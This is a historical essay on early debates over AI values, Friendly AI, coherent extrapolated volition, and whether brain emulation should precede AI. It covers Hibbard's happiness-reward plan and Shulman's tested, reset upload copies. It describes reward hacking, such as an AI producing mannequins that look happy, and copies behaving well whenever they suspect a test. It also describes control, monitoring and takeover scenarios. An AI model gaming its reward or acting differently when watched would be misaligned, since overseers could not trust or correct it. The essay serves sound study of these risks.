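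Goertzel guessed that the easy values would survive self-modification better, though he thought the hard ones had "at least a prayer of survival". But the easy values do the least to protect people. He admitted that an AI might become superhuman without ever learning to tell whether a person was happy, and spend its time on mathematics and weather data.

Yudkowsky (2002) answered the essay on 6 May in *Ben's Thoughts on AI Morality*, arguing that Goertzel had confused how general a concept is with how goals depend on one another. People's goals mostly involve moderately general concepts, such as "chair" rather than "furniture", because these are the easiest to picture and act on. An AI could come to find the main ideas of Friendliness just as easy to think with. He also thought abstract goals could be kept stable without great difficulty, as long as experience continued to correct them.

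Neither man had a self-modifying AI to test, and Goertzel said repeatedly that he was speculating. Even if he was right that abstract values last longer, they may do so partly because they leave more room for reinterpretation. An AI could keep pursuing "growth" through a thousand revisions while completely changing its idea of what growth is.

Goertzel's reasoning also applies to uploads. He thought an uploaded person would at least begin with human values, but also with human flaws. He imagined an aggressive and selfish upload with direct mental control of the world's weapons. He expected an upload's morals to change rapidly, because human cultures with the same biology had developed very different morals. If specific values are the most fragile, an upload might lose its attachment to particular people early on.

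### Joy, growth and choice

By February 2004 Goertzel had proposed an alternative principle. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004), he began with the idea of maximising happiness but quickly found it inadequate, because it might lead to a universe that was one endless wave of pleasure, with no thought or life as we know it. He therefore added growth, by which he meant an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe.

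This was still dangerous for humans, who are much less happy than a mind could be. A superintelligence that valued only happiness and growth might painlessly replace them with something better. So Goertzel added choice and called the result Voluntary Joyous Growth. Its rule was to "maximize happiness, growth and choice", and it would let people choose to be unhappy or to stagnate.

But choice is only one of three things to maximise, and Goertzel said it was not an absolute commandment. An example with invented scores shows how little protection it might give. Suppose leaving humanity alone scores 10 each for happiness, growth and choice, while replacing it with better minds scores 50 each for happiness and growth and 0 for choice. If the AI takes a weighted average, leaving humanity alone scores 10 whatever the weights, and replacing it scores less only if choice has more than 80 per cent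 of the weight. If a more advanced AI can make minds that score 500 each for happiness and growth, choice needs more than 98 per cent. Any fixed weight below 100 per cent will eventually be too low if the alternatives keep improving.

Goertzel considered a version in which choice came first and the other two values only settled conflicts. He preferred the more flexible rule, because putting choice first might let people shut themselves away forever in video games that made them unhappy. He also doubted that anyone could guarantee that people who wanted to keep living as they do now would be able to. He thought the supporters of superintelligence could lie about this, go ahead against most people's wishes, or persuade people to accept the risk, which was the option he favoured.

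He defended the principle partly by arguing that it could last. He thought growth, joy and choice were "attractors", patterns that tend to arise and persist in many kinds of system, and that an AI was more likely to keep values that matched the way the universe already develops. He also saw some beauty in a species recognising that its time had come and ending itself gracefully, though he added that he was being intentionally outrageous and did not want this to happen.

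A value is not necessarily good because it tends to last, so Goertzel's argument from durability does not give people a reason to prefer joy to power. He expected that if someone programmed an AI to lust for power, the lust would probably survive the AI's self-modifications, because it too was simple and abstract. He thought an AI was unlikely to acquire that lust by accident.

### An AI Buddha or an AI Big Brother

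Goertzel saw two plausible ways to proceed. One was to build an "AI Buddha", which would follow Voluntary Joyous Growth and improve itself without limit. He suggested giving it parts that only studied and simulated other minds, so that respect for those minds would be built into how the AI thought.

The other was an "AI Big Brother", or Singularity Steward, somewhat more intelligent than people. It would try to keep itself and humanity much as they were, and would stop anyone developing technology that could destroy the world. To do this, it might scan brains everywhere for thoughts of murder or self-improving AI, and in extreme cases alter the brains of rebellious researchers. Goertzel thought life under it could still be very pleasant, perhaps in small city-states of like-minded people with no economic worries. The Steward could also carry out slow, careful research into superintelligence,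 and go further only if the vast majority of humans agreed.

Goertzel thought the Steward would be much easier to build because its values would not have to survive repeated self-improvement. However, it would have the kind of control Leitl had called intrinsically evil, and Goertzel expected that whichever power bloc built it would want to use it for its own ends. A group of uploads who agreed not to enhance themselves could do the same job, but they would raise the same worry about who controlled them.

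Goertzel preferred the Buddha but thought it was riskier. He wanted researchers to experiment first with AIs below human level, and to build the Steward if the results were frightening enough. He conceded that researchers could learn only a limited amount from such experiments about minds far above human level. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) thought it unlikely that any method could guarantee Friendliness, and looked for ways to make it more probable.

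### Hibbard's plan to reward AI for human happiness

Hibbard had more faith in a value centred on humans. *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001) relied on reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries out actions and learns to repeat those that bring a reward. Developers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then build that ability into more powerful machines as the source of their rewards. These machines would learn to predict people's future happiness and work towards it. Hibbard described this as giving them unconditional love for all humans.

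Hibbard agreed with Yudkowsky that machines should not value self-interest. The outline of his talk *Super-intelligent Machines* has the heading "No Self-interest Value for Machines". He also did not trust a mind just because it was human in origin, since one chapter of his 2001 book draft *Götterdämmerung* is titled "Super-Intelligent Humans Must Love All Humans" and includes a section on "Emotional Conversion".

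Hibbard's critique of the Singularity Institute's guidelines, published in May 2003, is best known for its complaint that the guidelines neglected politics. He also objected that an AI following them would look for "valid" and "good" values, but neither word was strictly defined, so a wealthy corporation could define them to suit itself. And he asked what values would guide the AI in the meantime if it had to study most of humanity before it could work out what Friendliness was.

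The next day Yudkowsky conceded that his theory was incomplete. To work, it would have to describe everything in terms of physical things, the AI's sensory information, and computations that the AI knew how to perform. Until the AI was mature, he would keep it out of the real world and trust its programmers. He thought anyone who tried to build an AI to maximise profits would lack the understanding to control it and would destroy the world by accident, so he did not see selfish corporations as the main danger. In his view, people who fought over an AI's values were only "fighting over who gets to commit suicide".

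Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that someone who truly understood how to give a mind human morality would use that knowledge for anything small and mean. This is surprising, given his story of the four would-be chiefs. The third chief deceives himself but is not mean at all, and he could be a very good engineer.

Yudkowsky then challenged Hibbard to name one specific regulation that a government could enforce, which he said no supporter of AI regulation had yet done. On 29 May Hibbard proposed that any learning machine capable of more than about 10¹⁵ operations a second must have human happiness as its only initial reward. Harmless programs that needed more computing power could apply for exemptions.

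In the strict version of Hibbard's plan, only a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could build such machines. Powerful chips would stop working in large clusters unless they had an inspection certificate, and the police would recruit informers among AI designers. A looser version would license private projects but put government inspectors on their design teams. Hibbard said he had no experience of law enforcement and expected professionals to refine the details. He also listed developments that could wreck the plan, such as an AI that reached human level on much weaker hardware.

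According to Hibbard's message of 26 May, Goertzel thought Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about speed. Hibbard expected years or even decades between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity, which would give a frightened public time to demand action. Yudkowsky worried about an AI that improved itself too fast for any government to respond. Hibbard put the chance of unsafe AI without regulation close to 100 per cent, and thought even imperfect rules were worth having. But if a rule was dangerous, good enforcement would make things worse, because every project would have to build in the same mistake.

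### Counterfeit happiness

Yudkowsky thought the rule was fatal. In the exchange that Hibbard quoted on 30 May, Yudkowsky said that an AI rewarded for expressions of happiness could get its reward by giving everyone a euphoric drug. It could get even more from "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" that looked and sounded happy. The AI would appear to work well until it was powerful enough to replace people, so its builders would get no warning.

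Hibbard replied that only an unintelligent machine would pursue an immediate reward like this. An intelligent one would build a model of the world and learn that people are happy when they have families, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappy when they are addicted to drugs. He compared such a machine to a baby, who at first loves its mother for her warmth, milk and smiles, and gradually comes to value much more about her. He also said that he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice, but it had never occurred to him to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

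This describes a husband well, but he cares about his wife as well as the sound of her voice. Under Hibbard's rule, the AI would start out caring only about the reward. It would use its model of the world to get more of that reward, so a better model would also help it find substitutes that were easier to produce. The AI could know that a doll is not a woman and have no reason to care, so Yudkowsky did not need to claim that it would mistake one for the other.

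But Hibbard had a good reply about Yudkowsky's own theory. He said the same argument would count against any value defined in terms a machine could detect, and that the Singularity Institute avoided the problem only by leaving its goal undefined. Yudkowsky had already admitted that he would need such a definition.

Yudkowsky and Hibbard returned to the subject in June 2006, after Yudkowsky used Hibbard's proposal as an example in a draft book chapter. Yudkowsky asked whether the AI would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard objected that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do and would not be fooled by a picture.

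Yudkowsky answered that a trainer can correct only the mistakes that come up during training. A young AI cannot make trillions of molecular faces, so nobody can teach it at that stage that they don't count. Once it can make them, the reward they bring outweighs everyone's horrified frowns. He said we call this outcome stupid because we compare it with what the programmers wanted, but the AI does not read its code and return it to them if the code does the wrong thing.

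A calculation with invented numbers shows how accurate the recogniser would have to be. The matter in a 60-kilogram person would make 60 billion mannequins weighing a microgram each. Even if the recogniser gave each mannequin only a millionth of the score of a happy person, the mannequins together would score 60,000 times as much as the person. To remove the incentive to make them, the recogniser would have to score them at almost exactly zero, and do the same for every other substitute that a superintelligence could invent.

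Hibbard said he had improved the design in 2004. The AI would keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, and the people it currently recognised would confirm or correct its judgements. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference. This is a little unfair, because continual correction would catch many ordinary mistakes while people could still object. But it would not help in the case that worried him, because if the AI ever counted the mannequins as people, it would also let them confirm or correct its judgements about who else was a person.

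### What people would want if they knew more

In May 2004 Yudkowsky replaced his 2001 account of Friendliness with a proposal that a superintelligence should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". This is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished they were, and had developed further together.

Yudkowsky began with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so someone who knows this and hands him box A has not really helped him. Yudkowsky said that Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was.

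In a harder case, Fred decides to murder Steve. He says that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him, but his real reason is hatred. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. If he hated Steve less, his plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition. Here the AI has to consider how Fred would think if his character changed, since more knowledge alone might not be enough.

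Yudkowsky named the main ways such predictions can go wrong. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when Fred has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when he will complain whether or not he gets the banana. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to Fred as he is now.

The AI would make these predictions for everybody and look for wishes that agreed. A strong, settled preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. The AI would need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand. Yudkowsky thought this was a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the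 cheesecakes we have. If the predictions were too chaotic, a young AI was supposed to call a programmer or shut itself down.

He didn't intend this procedure to run the world forever. Its first job was to work out what procedure people would want instead, and it might then replace itself with something completely different. Two days after writing the essay, he decided his own rules about agreement might make such a replacement too difficult, and said those rules might not belong in the first version. He left them in the text to show that he was still working on the problem.

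### What Yudkowsky kept and what he dropped

Yudkowsky kept the main idea from 2001, that programmers would make moral mistakes and should build an AI that could correct them. He still wanted the AI to draw on all of humanity and to be able to rewrite even the method it started with.

To explain why, he imagined unusually careful al-Qaeda programmers building a superintelligence. He would advise them to ask what they would think if they knew more, rather than trust their present opinions. They would give him the same advice, and tell him to include everyone in the world, since they could hardly expect him to include only Muslims. He concluded that he should follow the advice himself. This is a good argument for modesty, but it works only on people who already suspect they may be wrong.

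In 2001 the AI was to become a moral philosopher in its own right. The biggest change by 2004 was that it would instead predict the moral conclusions that people themselves would reach, and would not need a conscience of its own. Yudkowsky now preferred to call it a "Really Powerful Optimization Process".

He also became less sure that the result would be kind. In 2001 he had expected people's selfish preferences to cancel out. Now he worried that perhaps only 20 per cent of people would be nice. The rest might let anyone with a computer create innocent minds and torture them, since the voters would lose nothing by it. He called this "a real possibility" but did not want to forbid it in advance. When Christian Rovner, who put several questions to him, said this made him uncomfortable, Yudkowsky replied that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three of them wrong.

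The interim rules of 2001 had forbidden an AI to alter people against their will. By 2004 Yudkowsky was no longer certain that people should be protected from every unwanted effect of other people's choices. He thought something about even a good future would horrify us, much as the America of 2000 would have horrified many Americans in 1800. One of his examples was that everyone might be uploaded whether they liked it or not, which he had told Corbin and Leitl in 2002 would not be Friendly.

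As a safeguard, he suggested a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He would also let the programmers switch the AI off before the final decision, but not steer it towards an outcome they liked. Choosing a Last Judge would be easier than choosing the first person to upload, because a bad judge could approve a terrible future or block a good one but could not rule over people. But the judge would have only present-day values to use in deciding whether a horrifying future was a moral advance or a mistake in the program.

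In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) objected that people's extrapolated wishes might never agree. If the AI then shut itself down, other groups would still build theirs by different methods, and Yudkowsky had advised his followers to ignore politics. The objection is sound, because a safe failure protects people from one project but not from its competitors.

Hibbard also thought the new theory resembled his own, since both combined information about everyone into a single goal. It did, but Yudkowsky's AI would predict what people would think of a world full of mannequins, and they would reject it. This makes counterfeiting harder only if the AI is really predicting people's opinions. Yudkowsky joked that a programmer could give the name "extrapolation" to a process that imagined Fred as a potted plant and interpreted the waving of his leaves. To avoid subtler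 versions of this mistake, programmers would have to define the right kind of prediction as precisely as Hibbard needed to define happiness.

### Extrapolation as an imagined upload

When Rovner asked how anyone could work out what people would think if they knew more, Yudkowsky answered that the AI would, in principle, estimate what would happen if someone inserted new knowledge into your mind, let you think for a year, and looked at your opinions after you had grown for fifty years. Defenders of uploading hoped to make very similar upgrades to a real person.

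Yudkowsky wanted the AI to predict the outcome without creating a conscious simulation. It would not need to predict every individual correctly; it might, for instance, be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree on something. He admitted that this restriction might bias the results, especially on the question of which simulations are conscious.

An imagined upgrade is safer than a real one in that the extrapolated Fred has no power of his own. An upload who goes wrong during a real enhancement may already be able to prevent anyone from reversing it. The AI can also compare many versions of Fred, give less weight to the strangest, and check them all against versions of everyone else. These safeguards largely address the worry that one person would abuse great power, but not the worry that changing a mind can damage its values.

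The AI therefore needs a way to tell which changes to Fred are legitimate. Yudkowsky's main test is whether Fred wants them. Fred would like to hate less, so the AI may consider what he would think with less hatred. But someone else may be ashamed of feeling pity and want to be more hard-hearted. By the same test, the AI should consider what that person would think without pity. Other people's wishes might outweigh the result, but the change does not count as damage under this test.

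The order of the changes can matter too. Suppose Fred wishes he were less timid, but his timidity also makes him careful of other people's feelings. If he learns this before he changes, he may decide to stay as he is, but if he becomes bold first, he may not mind the loss. An AI that tried both orders would get different answers, and under Yudkowsky's rules it would have to leave the question open. If every order led to the same loss, the answers would agree and the AI would have no such warning.

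That autumn, SL4 list member Michael Wilson described a similar danger in *Re: The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He warned that extrapolation might remove something a person would have considered important. The original person could not recognise the loss, and the extrapolated person would not report it. Wilson wanted the AI running the process to act as a neutral party and look for such gaps. But to recognise a loss that neither version of the person can see, the AI would need its own standard of what is worth keeping, and the procedure was meant to get that standard from people.

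Yudkowsky knew that the test could not justify itself. He pointed out that you cannot ask how you would define wisdom if you were wiser, because you would already need the definition. He therefore started by asking how you would define it if you knew more and thought faster, then used that definition for the next step. He treated more knowledge and more thought as safe improvements. Yet in 1999 he had told den Otter that a person would need a superintelligence's help to become much more intelligent without being damaged. If greater intelligence can damage a real Fred, an accurate prediction of a more intelligent Fred will include the damage, unless the AI knows how to improve him without causing it.

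An AI that knew this could also guide a real upload through the same steps. Samantha Atkins asked why humanity should not simply improve itself instead of depending on an alien "gift". Yudkowsky replied that the best solution he could imagine was for the AI to give people breathing space to grow up. They could then change themselves under its protection, and he advised them to do it very slowly.

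## 2003 to 2026: whether brain emulation should come before AI

Yudkowsky's advice that people change themselves slowly, under an AI's protection, assumed that AI would come before uploads. Bostrom had assumed the same order a year earlier, in his 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI. He listed uploading among the technologies that a superintelligence would probably develop, along with space travel and an end to ageing. He wanted its designers to make philanthropy its top goal and to build it as soon as they could do so with great care, because it could help people survive other dangers, such as a war fought with nanotechnology. Over the next decade, he and several colleagues looked more closely at the opposite order. Many of them came to wish that uploads could arrive first, but they disagreed about whether anyone should try to make that happen.

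### The bird and the aeroplane

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), where he considered a proposal to scan people neuron by neuron and slowly upgrade them to superintelligence before anyone built an AI. He asked whether this was possible before asking whether it was desirable, so that nobody would get attached to an option they didn't have.

Yudkowsky thought brain emulation was very unlikely to come before AI. A computer that faithfully simulates a messy biological brain needs far more power than the brain itself has. The scanner would probably require advanced nanotechnology, which could also produce a desktop computer more powerful than all living human brains combined. For years before the first complete scan, researchers would have detailed recordings of neural circuits and would be trying to learn from them. To make the upload more intelligent,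 someone would also have to understand how the brain's parts contribute to intelligence. AI builders could use the same computing power, recordings and understanding. He compared starting with emulation to enlarging a bird to the size of a Boeing 747, when building the aeroplane would be easier.

The step about nanotechnology looks weaker now because laboratories map brain tissue with electron microscopes, a possibility he had allowed for in a footnote. A scan therefore need not arrive at the same time as enormous computing power. The step about understanding the brain applies only to upgrades. An upload that ran fast and was copied many times could be very useful, or very dangerous, without being cleverer than the original person.

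On whether the plan was desirable, he granted that a nice human starts with all the moral complexity that an AI's makers would have to supply. But he pointed out that merely changing a brain's chemical balance can trigger schizophrenia, and that a malicious enhanced human might be creative enough to build a self-improving AI. An AI's designers could include layers of precautions that evolution never gave the brain.

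He wasn't very confident in this view, and said he might change jobs if someone found a safer and easier way to enhance people. His better argument was that working on Friendly AI was a hedge. If everyone stopped that work to wait for enhanced humans, and AI turned out to be easier, the wait could be fatal, whereas starting early would do no harm even if AI turned out to be much harder. This is a good reason to work on Friendly AI, but not to oppose uploads.

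### Flaws that people already understand

Chalmers (2010) brought the comparison to academic philosophers in *The Singularity*, which distinguished "human-based" AI, made by emulating or enhancing human minds, from every other kind. He expected human-based systems to keep the basic values of the people they came from, although their circumstances might change other values. A wish for self-preservation, for example, might lead uploads to value uploads more than people with bodies would. He expected bigger differences if designers made many copies of one person or adjusted an upload's values after starting it.

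Chalmers thought uploads would probably inherit the flaws in human values, but he called these "imperfections that we understand well" and thought the risks might be smaller for that reason. People do understand vanity and ambition well enough to have invented elections and audits, which work on officials who think at the same speed as their auditors. The advantage is limited, though, because nobody has observed how an ambitious person behaves when thinking a thousand times faster than everyone else.

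Chalmers also separated what would be good for existing humans from what would be good overall. He saw much to recommend emulation on grounds of human self-interest, partly because people might survive by becoming uploads. He left the moral question open, since someone might instead create an objectively better species.

Chalmers thought that starting with good values did not guarantee keeping them, whether or not the mind was human-based. In a crisis, a well-meaning system might have to build a powerful successor at once to save the world, with no time to get the successor's values right. Even a successor that was merely neutral about human survival could end it. He suggested giving the first systems a strong dislike of creating others, so that people could study each generation before allowing the next. Engineers might be able to build this dislike into an AI, but for an upload they would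 have to find somebody who already had it or rely on a promise.

In June 2011, Anders Sandberg made a stronger case for uploads in a reply on the Extropians' mailing list. He had remarked earlier that most conclusions at his Oxford institute and at the Singularity Institute favoured uploads as the more survivable route. Richard Loosemore, another list member, had concluded the opposite, arguing that designers might control an AI's motives but could not control an unmodified upload's at all.

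Sandberg (2011), in *Isn't Bostrom seriously bordering on the reactionary?*, answered that control would first require designers to know which motives were safe, including in situations they had never imagined. They would then have to implement those motives correctly while rivals hurried them and their own organisations made the usual mistakes. Human motives are unreliable, but people have long experience with them.

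Speed mattered even more to Sandberg. He thought an AI might improve itself so quickly that a single goal came to direct most of the future. A brain is messy and takes a lot of computing power to simulate, so he expected uploads to become more intelligent only slowly, leaving time for police and markets to restrain them. People had, after all, built "complex societies out of unfriendly humans". Uploads therefore don't have to be kind for his argument to hold, as long as they stay roughly equal, though he admitted that huge numbers of copies of one person could upset this.

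### Copies that can be tested and reset

Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) had already described how such copies might behave. It used "superorganism" for a group of related uploads whose members would readily sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. In an Oxford talk that January, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman had applied the idea to intelligent software in general and compared the result to social insects.

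Some uploads might agree to be deleted. Shulman noted that many people think they survive as long as someone psychologically continuous with them goes on living. Such a person, like the uploads Hanson had imagined, might not much mind having a copy deleted and replaced by last night's saved version. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death, especially if another copy could take up their lives.

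Employers would find these people extremely useful. They could save an upload when it was most alert, start a copy for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. They could also test training methods on thousands of copies, keep the best performer as the template for the next round, and delete the rest. An upload that wanted to go on living would resist all of this. If wages had fallen to the cost of computer time, as Hanson predicted in 1994, even a modest productivity advantage could let superorganisms displace everyone else.

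The same methods could produce copies whose loyalty an employer or government had good reason to trust. Testers could give copies psychological examinations and stage temptations for them while monitoring their software directly. Staged temptations test a candidate's actions, unlike Lorrey's lie detectors, which test beliefs. Since an upload's surroundings can also be software, testers could even let a copy think it had seized power and see how it ruled.

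Such tests would provide better evidence than anyone has ever had about a human leader, but an upload who knew about them might behave well whenever it suspected one. The testers would also be deceiving and then deleting people, possibly millions of them, and a candidate decent enough to deserve the job might refuse to allow it.

A copy that passed every test could still change once it started work. Shulman proposed letting each copy work for a short time and then replacing it with a fresh copy of the same saved state. Suppose, for illustration, that an upload has a 2 per cent chance of becoming disloyal in each year of service. After fifty years, the chance that it is still loyal is only about 36 per cent. If its employer resets it every week, the chance that it becomes disloyal in any one week is about 0.04 per cent, and the next reset undoes the change.

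But a reset restores the saved state along with any faults the tests missed, and every copy has the same faults. If three guards each have an independent 10 per cent chance of taking a bribe, the chance that all three take it is one in a thousand. Three fresh copies of one of these guards, offered the same bribe in the same way, will probably all give the same answer, so the chance that all three accept is close to 10 per cent. The copies are easier to test than three different guards, but much worse at checking one another.

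Shulman saw that a government could staff its army, police and civil service with identical loyal copies, perhaps one for every other resident. The copies could enforce a liberal constitution, or maintain a permanent tyranny without fear of a mutiny. Resetting them to a saved version offers no protection against whoever chooses that version, and it removes an older protection against tyrants, that their soldiers may change their minds.

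Superorganisms might also be more willing to fight. In Shulman's example, a country can destroy its enemy by striking first, but retaliation will kill 90 per cent of its own inhabitants. Ordinary people would be appalled by this, but a superorganism could use the spoils of war to replace the lost copies, and might regard the deaths as part of its daily routine. Den Otter had expected deterrence to work between uploads because each would want to survive, but the uploads in a superorganism would not care about their own survival in the same way.

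Copying could also help enemies keep a treaty. Two states that distrust each other could form joint inspection teams from copies loyal to each side. The inspectors would run inside a program that both sides could examine, and could send only short public messages, which would leave little room for hidden ones. Regular resets would erase their memory of any military secrets they saw. Each state could then let the other's inspectors go everywhere. If enough superorganisms joined, the system would become a singleton and could stop competition from pushing uploads into alterations that made them more productive but less sane.

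Shulman did not assume that this would happen before competition changed uploads' values beyond recognition. He suggested selecting and testing the earliest uploads very carefully, since they might determine the character of everything that followed.

### Hanson's doubts about superorganisms

Hanson thought Shulman had overrated shared values. He observed in *Shulman On Superorgs* that organisms and companies often achieve strong loyalty on a small scale but much less on a large one. Copies that specialised in different jobs would grow apart, and there might be no known way to merge what they had learned. An employer who prevented this by constantly returning to one saved version would lose much of the innovation. Evolution had also favoured loyalty to teams for a very long time, so increasing it further would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility.

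He thought contracts and property rights could solve most of the problem. Before being copied, an upload could agree that the copy would start with certain resources and end its life when it could no longer pay for its computer. Copies would need enforceable property rights anyway, to protect themselves from other families of uploads, and applying the same rules within a family would take little extra effort.

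This is a good argument against the idea that one superorganism would take over the economy by being more efficient. It is less reassuring about an army, because a ruler might gladly accept slightly less inventive soldiers if they never mutinied.

Hanson developed his own scenario in *The Age of Em* (2016), where an "em" is an upload. He compared emulation to moving old software to a new machine, which programmers can do without understanding the software. He therefore assumed that people could adjust ems only in limited ways, which let him use ordinary economics and social science to predict how they would live. He expected most ems to be copies of fewer than a thousand unusually productive people.

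If that is right, ems would keep most of human nature during this period, though they would not be a typical sample of humans. But Hanson thought the period might last only a year or two of ordinary time, because ems would live through so much history in it. A peaceful age of ems could end before biological humans had adjusted to it, and something more powerful would probably follow.

### What a head start would be worth

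In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that a world of uploads would not be stable. If human researchers can eventually design a human-level AI, uploaded researchers can do it faster. Uploads would either build AI or find a lasting way to stop the research. She was most interested in whether they would do this more safely than we would.

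She gave two main reasons to hope so. The first concerned arms races, in which the leader may drop safety work to stay ahead. The United States built a nuclear bomb about four years before the next country did. If a project with a four-year lead used uploads that thought a thousand times faster than people, they would have 4,000 years of thinking time to design a safe AI.

The second reason was that fast uploads would find computers slow to improve. If computers double in power every eighteen months, uploads running at a thousand times human speed would wait 1,500 of their own years for each doubling. Better hardware tends to make dangerous AI easier to build, so the danger would grow more slowly relative to the uploads' efforts to understand it. This argument holds only if the uploads don't also work on hardware, which someone would surely want to employ them to do.

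The 4,000 years depend on conditions that might not hold. There must be enough spare hardware to run uploads that fast, rivals must not steal or copy the technology, and the uploads must stay sane, cooperative and interested in the same problem the whole time. Regular resets would help keep them sane, but a researcher who forgets everything each month will never master a hard subject. The project would have to let some uploads learn and change, which brings back the risk of drift.

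People who wanted to build AI carelessly would have this time too. In the LessWrong discussion *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress toward a positive Singularity?*, one participant argued that emulation would speed up safe and unsafe research alike, so careful researchers would gain only if they controlled most of the uploads. Another replied that the race would at least be fairer, because without uploads the careful side needs a large advantage to make up for its much harder problem. They added that whoever dominated emulation, even for other reasons, would already have most of what they wanted from AI and could stop and think.

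### The neuromorphic objection

That discussion concerned the report of a two-day workshop held in 2011, after the Singularity Institute's annual summit. According to passages quoted in the discussion, the workshop put the chance of a "win" at roughly 14 per cent if AI came before emulation, whether or not the AI's makers were aiming for Friendliness.

The report tentatively recommended against speeding up work on emulation, because doing so would, if anything, make machine superintelligence arrive sooner and leave less time to prepare. It acknowledged many shortcomings in how the group had collected its members' estimates, so the 14 per cent figure reflects opinion at the meeting more than any measurement.

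One participant later wrote that the great surprise of the workshops was that everybody wished uploads could come first. They did not distrust a faithful upload, but they feared that the neuroscience needed to make one would first produce neuromorphic AI, which copies principles of the brain without copying any particular person. Such a mind would have had no human upbringing and might have none of our emotions.

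The objection depends on the order in which researchers acquire the necessary knowledge. Salamon listed three requirements for emulation: powerful computers, brain imaging and enough computational neuroscience to interpret the images. All three would also help people trying to build a brain-like AI, who could stop much earlier. They could borrow a learning rule from the cortex and ignore the thousands of other details that make someone a particular person. They would not need to reproduce compassion, for example.

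In the LessWrong discussion, a sceptic doubted that this would be easy. He argued that understanding a neuron doesn't tell you how to build a mind, just as understanding a transistor doesn't. Someone answered that evolution had already adapted neurons for making intelligence, and that researchers had a working brain to study. Some of the brain's subsystems are simpler than the whole, so people would probably simulate those first.

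A more careful programme might support only the research that helps emulation more than AI. Better scanning looks like the best candidate, since a map of connections is of little use for designing a new mind, while a good model of neurons might be very useful. But scanning is still risky, because AI developers could train artificial networks to imitate partial brain recordings years before anyone had a complete human scan. An industry that spent decades collecting such expensive data seems unlikely to leave it unused.

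AI researchers disagreed about how much emulation mattered. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a guide to Bostrom's later book, reports a survey about which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. At conferences on general AI, 46 per cent of respondents included whole brain emulation, but none of the leading AI researchers did.

### Bostrom's two transitions

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom combined these arguments to consider whether people who preferred emulation to come first should therefore promote it. He pointed out that a push towards emulation might instead yield neuromorphic AI, which he considered the most dangerous kind. It would be messier than an AI built from clear principles, so its makers would find it harder to give it the values they chose, and it would lack the human values that an upload gets from the original person.

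Even if the push succeeded and people safely handled the arrival of uploads, they would still face what he called a second transition, from uploads to a more powerful AI. Anyone who favours uploads therefore has to add up the risks of both transitions.

In the table's decision tree, people either push for emulation or don't, and then one of three technologies arrives first. "Synthetic AI" is AI that does not copy the brain. All the figures are invented. The chance of getting safely through the arrival of uploads is set at 85 per cent. The chance of then getting safely from uploads to AI is set at 70 per cent, because the uploads have had time to prepare.

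| What arrives first | Chance of a good outcome | Chance it arrives first without a push | Chance it arrives first with a push |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Synthetic AI | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Neuromorphic AI | 30% | 15% | 30% |
| Uploads, followed by AI | 0.85 × 0.70 = 59.5% | 5% | 20% |
| **Overall chance of a good outcome** | | **47.5%** | **45.9%** |

Pushing for uploads makes things slightly worse, even though uploads are the best of the three. The push takes 30 percentage points from synthetic AI and divides them equally between uploads and neuromorphic AI. Each point that goes to neuromorphic AI worsens the odds about twice as much as a point that goes to uploads improves them. With these outcomes, a push is worthwhile only if more than about 68 per cent of what it takes from synthetic AI goes to uploads.

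The answer also depends on how much uploads would help with the second transition. If they made the chance of getting through it 90 per cent instead of 70, the overall chance would be 49.3 per cent with a push and 48.3 per cent without one. If they didn't help at all, the chance of getting through the second transition would be 50 per cent, the same as for synthetic AI today. The overall chance with uploads first would then be only 0.85 × 0.50, or 42.5 per cent, and there would be no reason to want them first.

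People who are very pessimistic about AI should be the easiest to persuade that uploads should come first. The workshop put the chance of surviving AI without uploads at 14 per cent. If uploads were 85 per cent likely to arrive safely, they would need to raise the chance of surviving the later move to AI only to about 16.5 per cent to break even. This may be why the participants wished for uploads, even though they objected to pushing for them.

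Bostrom was not sure that uploads would make anything easier. He wrote that whether their human motives are reassuring depends on one's view of human nature. He also questioned Sandberg's expectation of a slower takeoff, but thought it might be right because emulation uses computers less efficiently than AI could and may improve mainly by running faster and in more copies. He added that anyone confident that uploads would come first anyway had no reason to hurry them, because a later arrival would leave more time to work out how to control superintelligence.

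He also expected that, before scans could preserve someone's beliefs and personality, cruder ones would probably produce distorted, partly human minds. The table omits this possibility. A damaged upload might have human ambition without the affections that restrain it, and its makers might not notice if it could still do its job.

### Slow computers and stolen minds

The computer scientist Peter Eckersley and Sandberg were more willing to recommend action. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014), they concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner. With less powerful computers, the first uploads would be few or slow, and society would have time to adjust as the hardware improved. If emulation came after decades of more progress in computing, the first successful scan might be copied almost at once into a vast population of fast-running minds.

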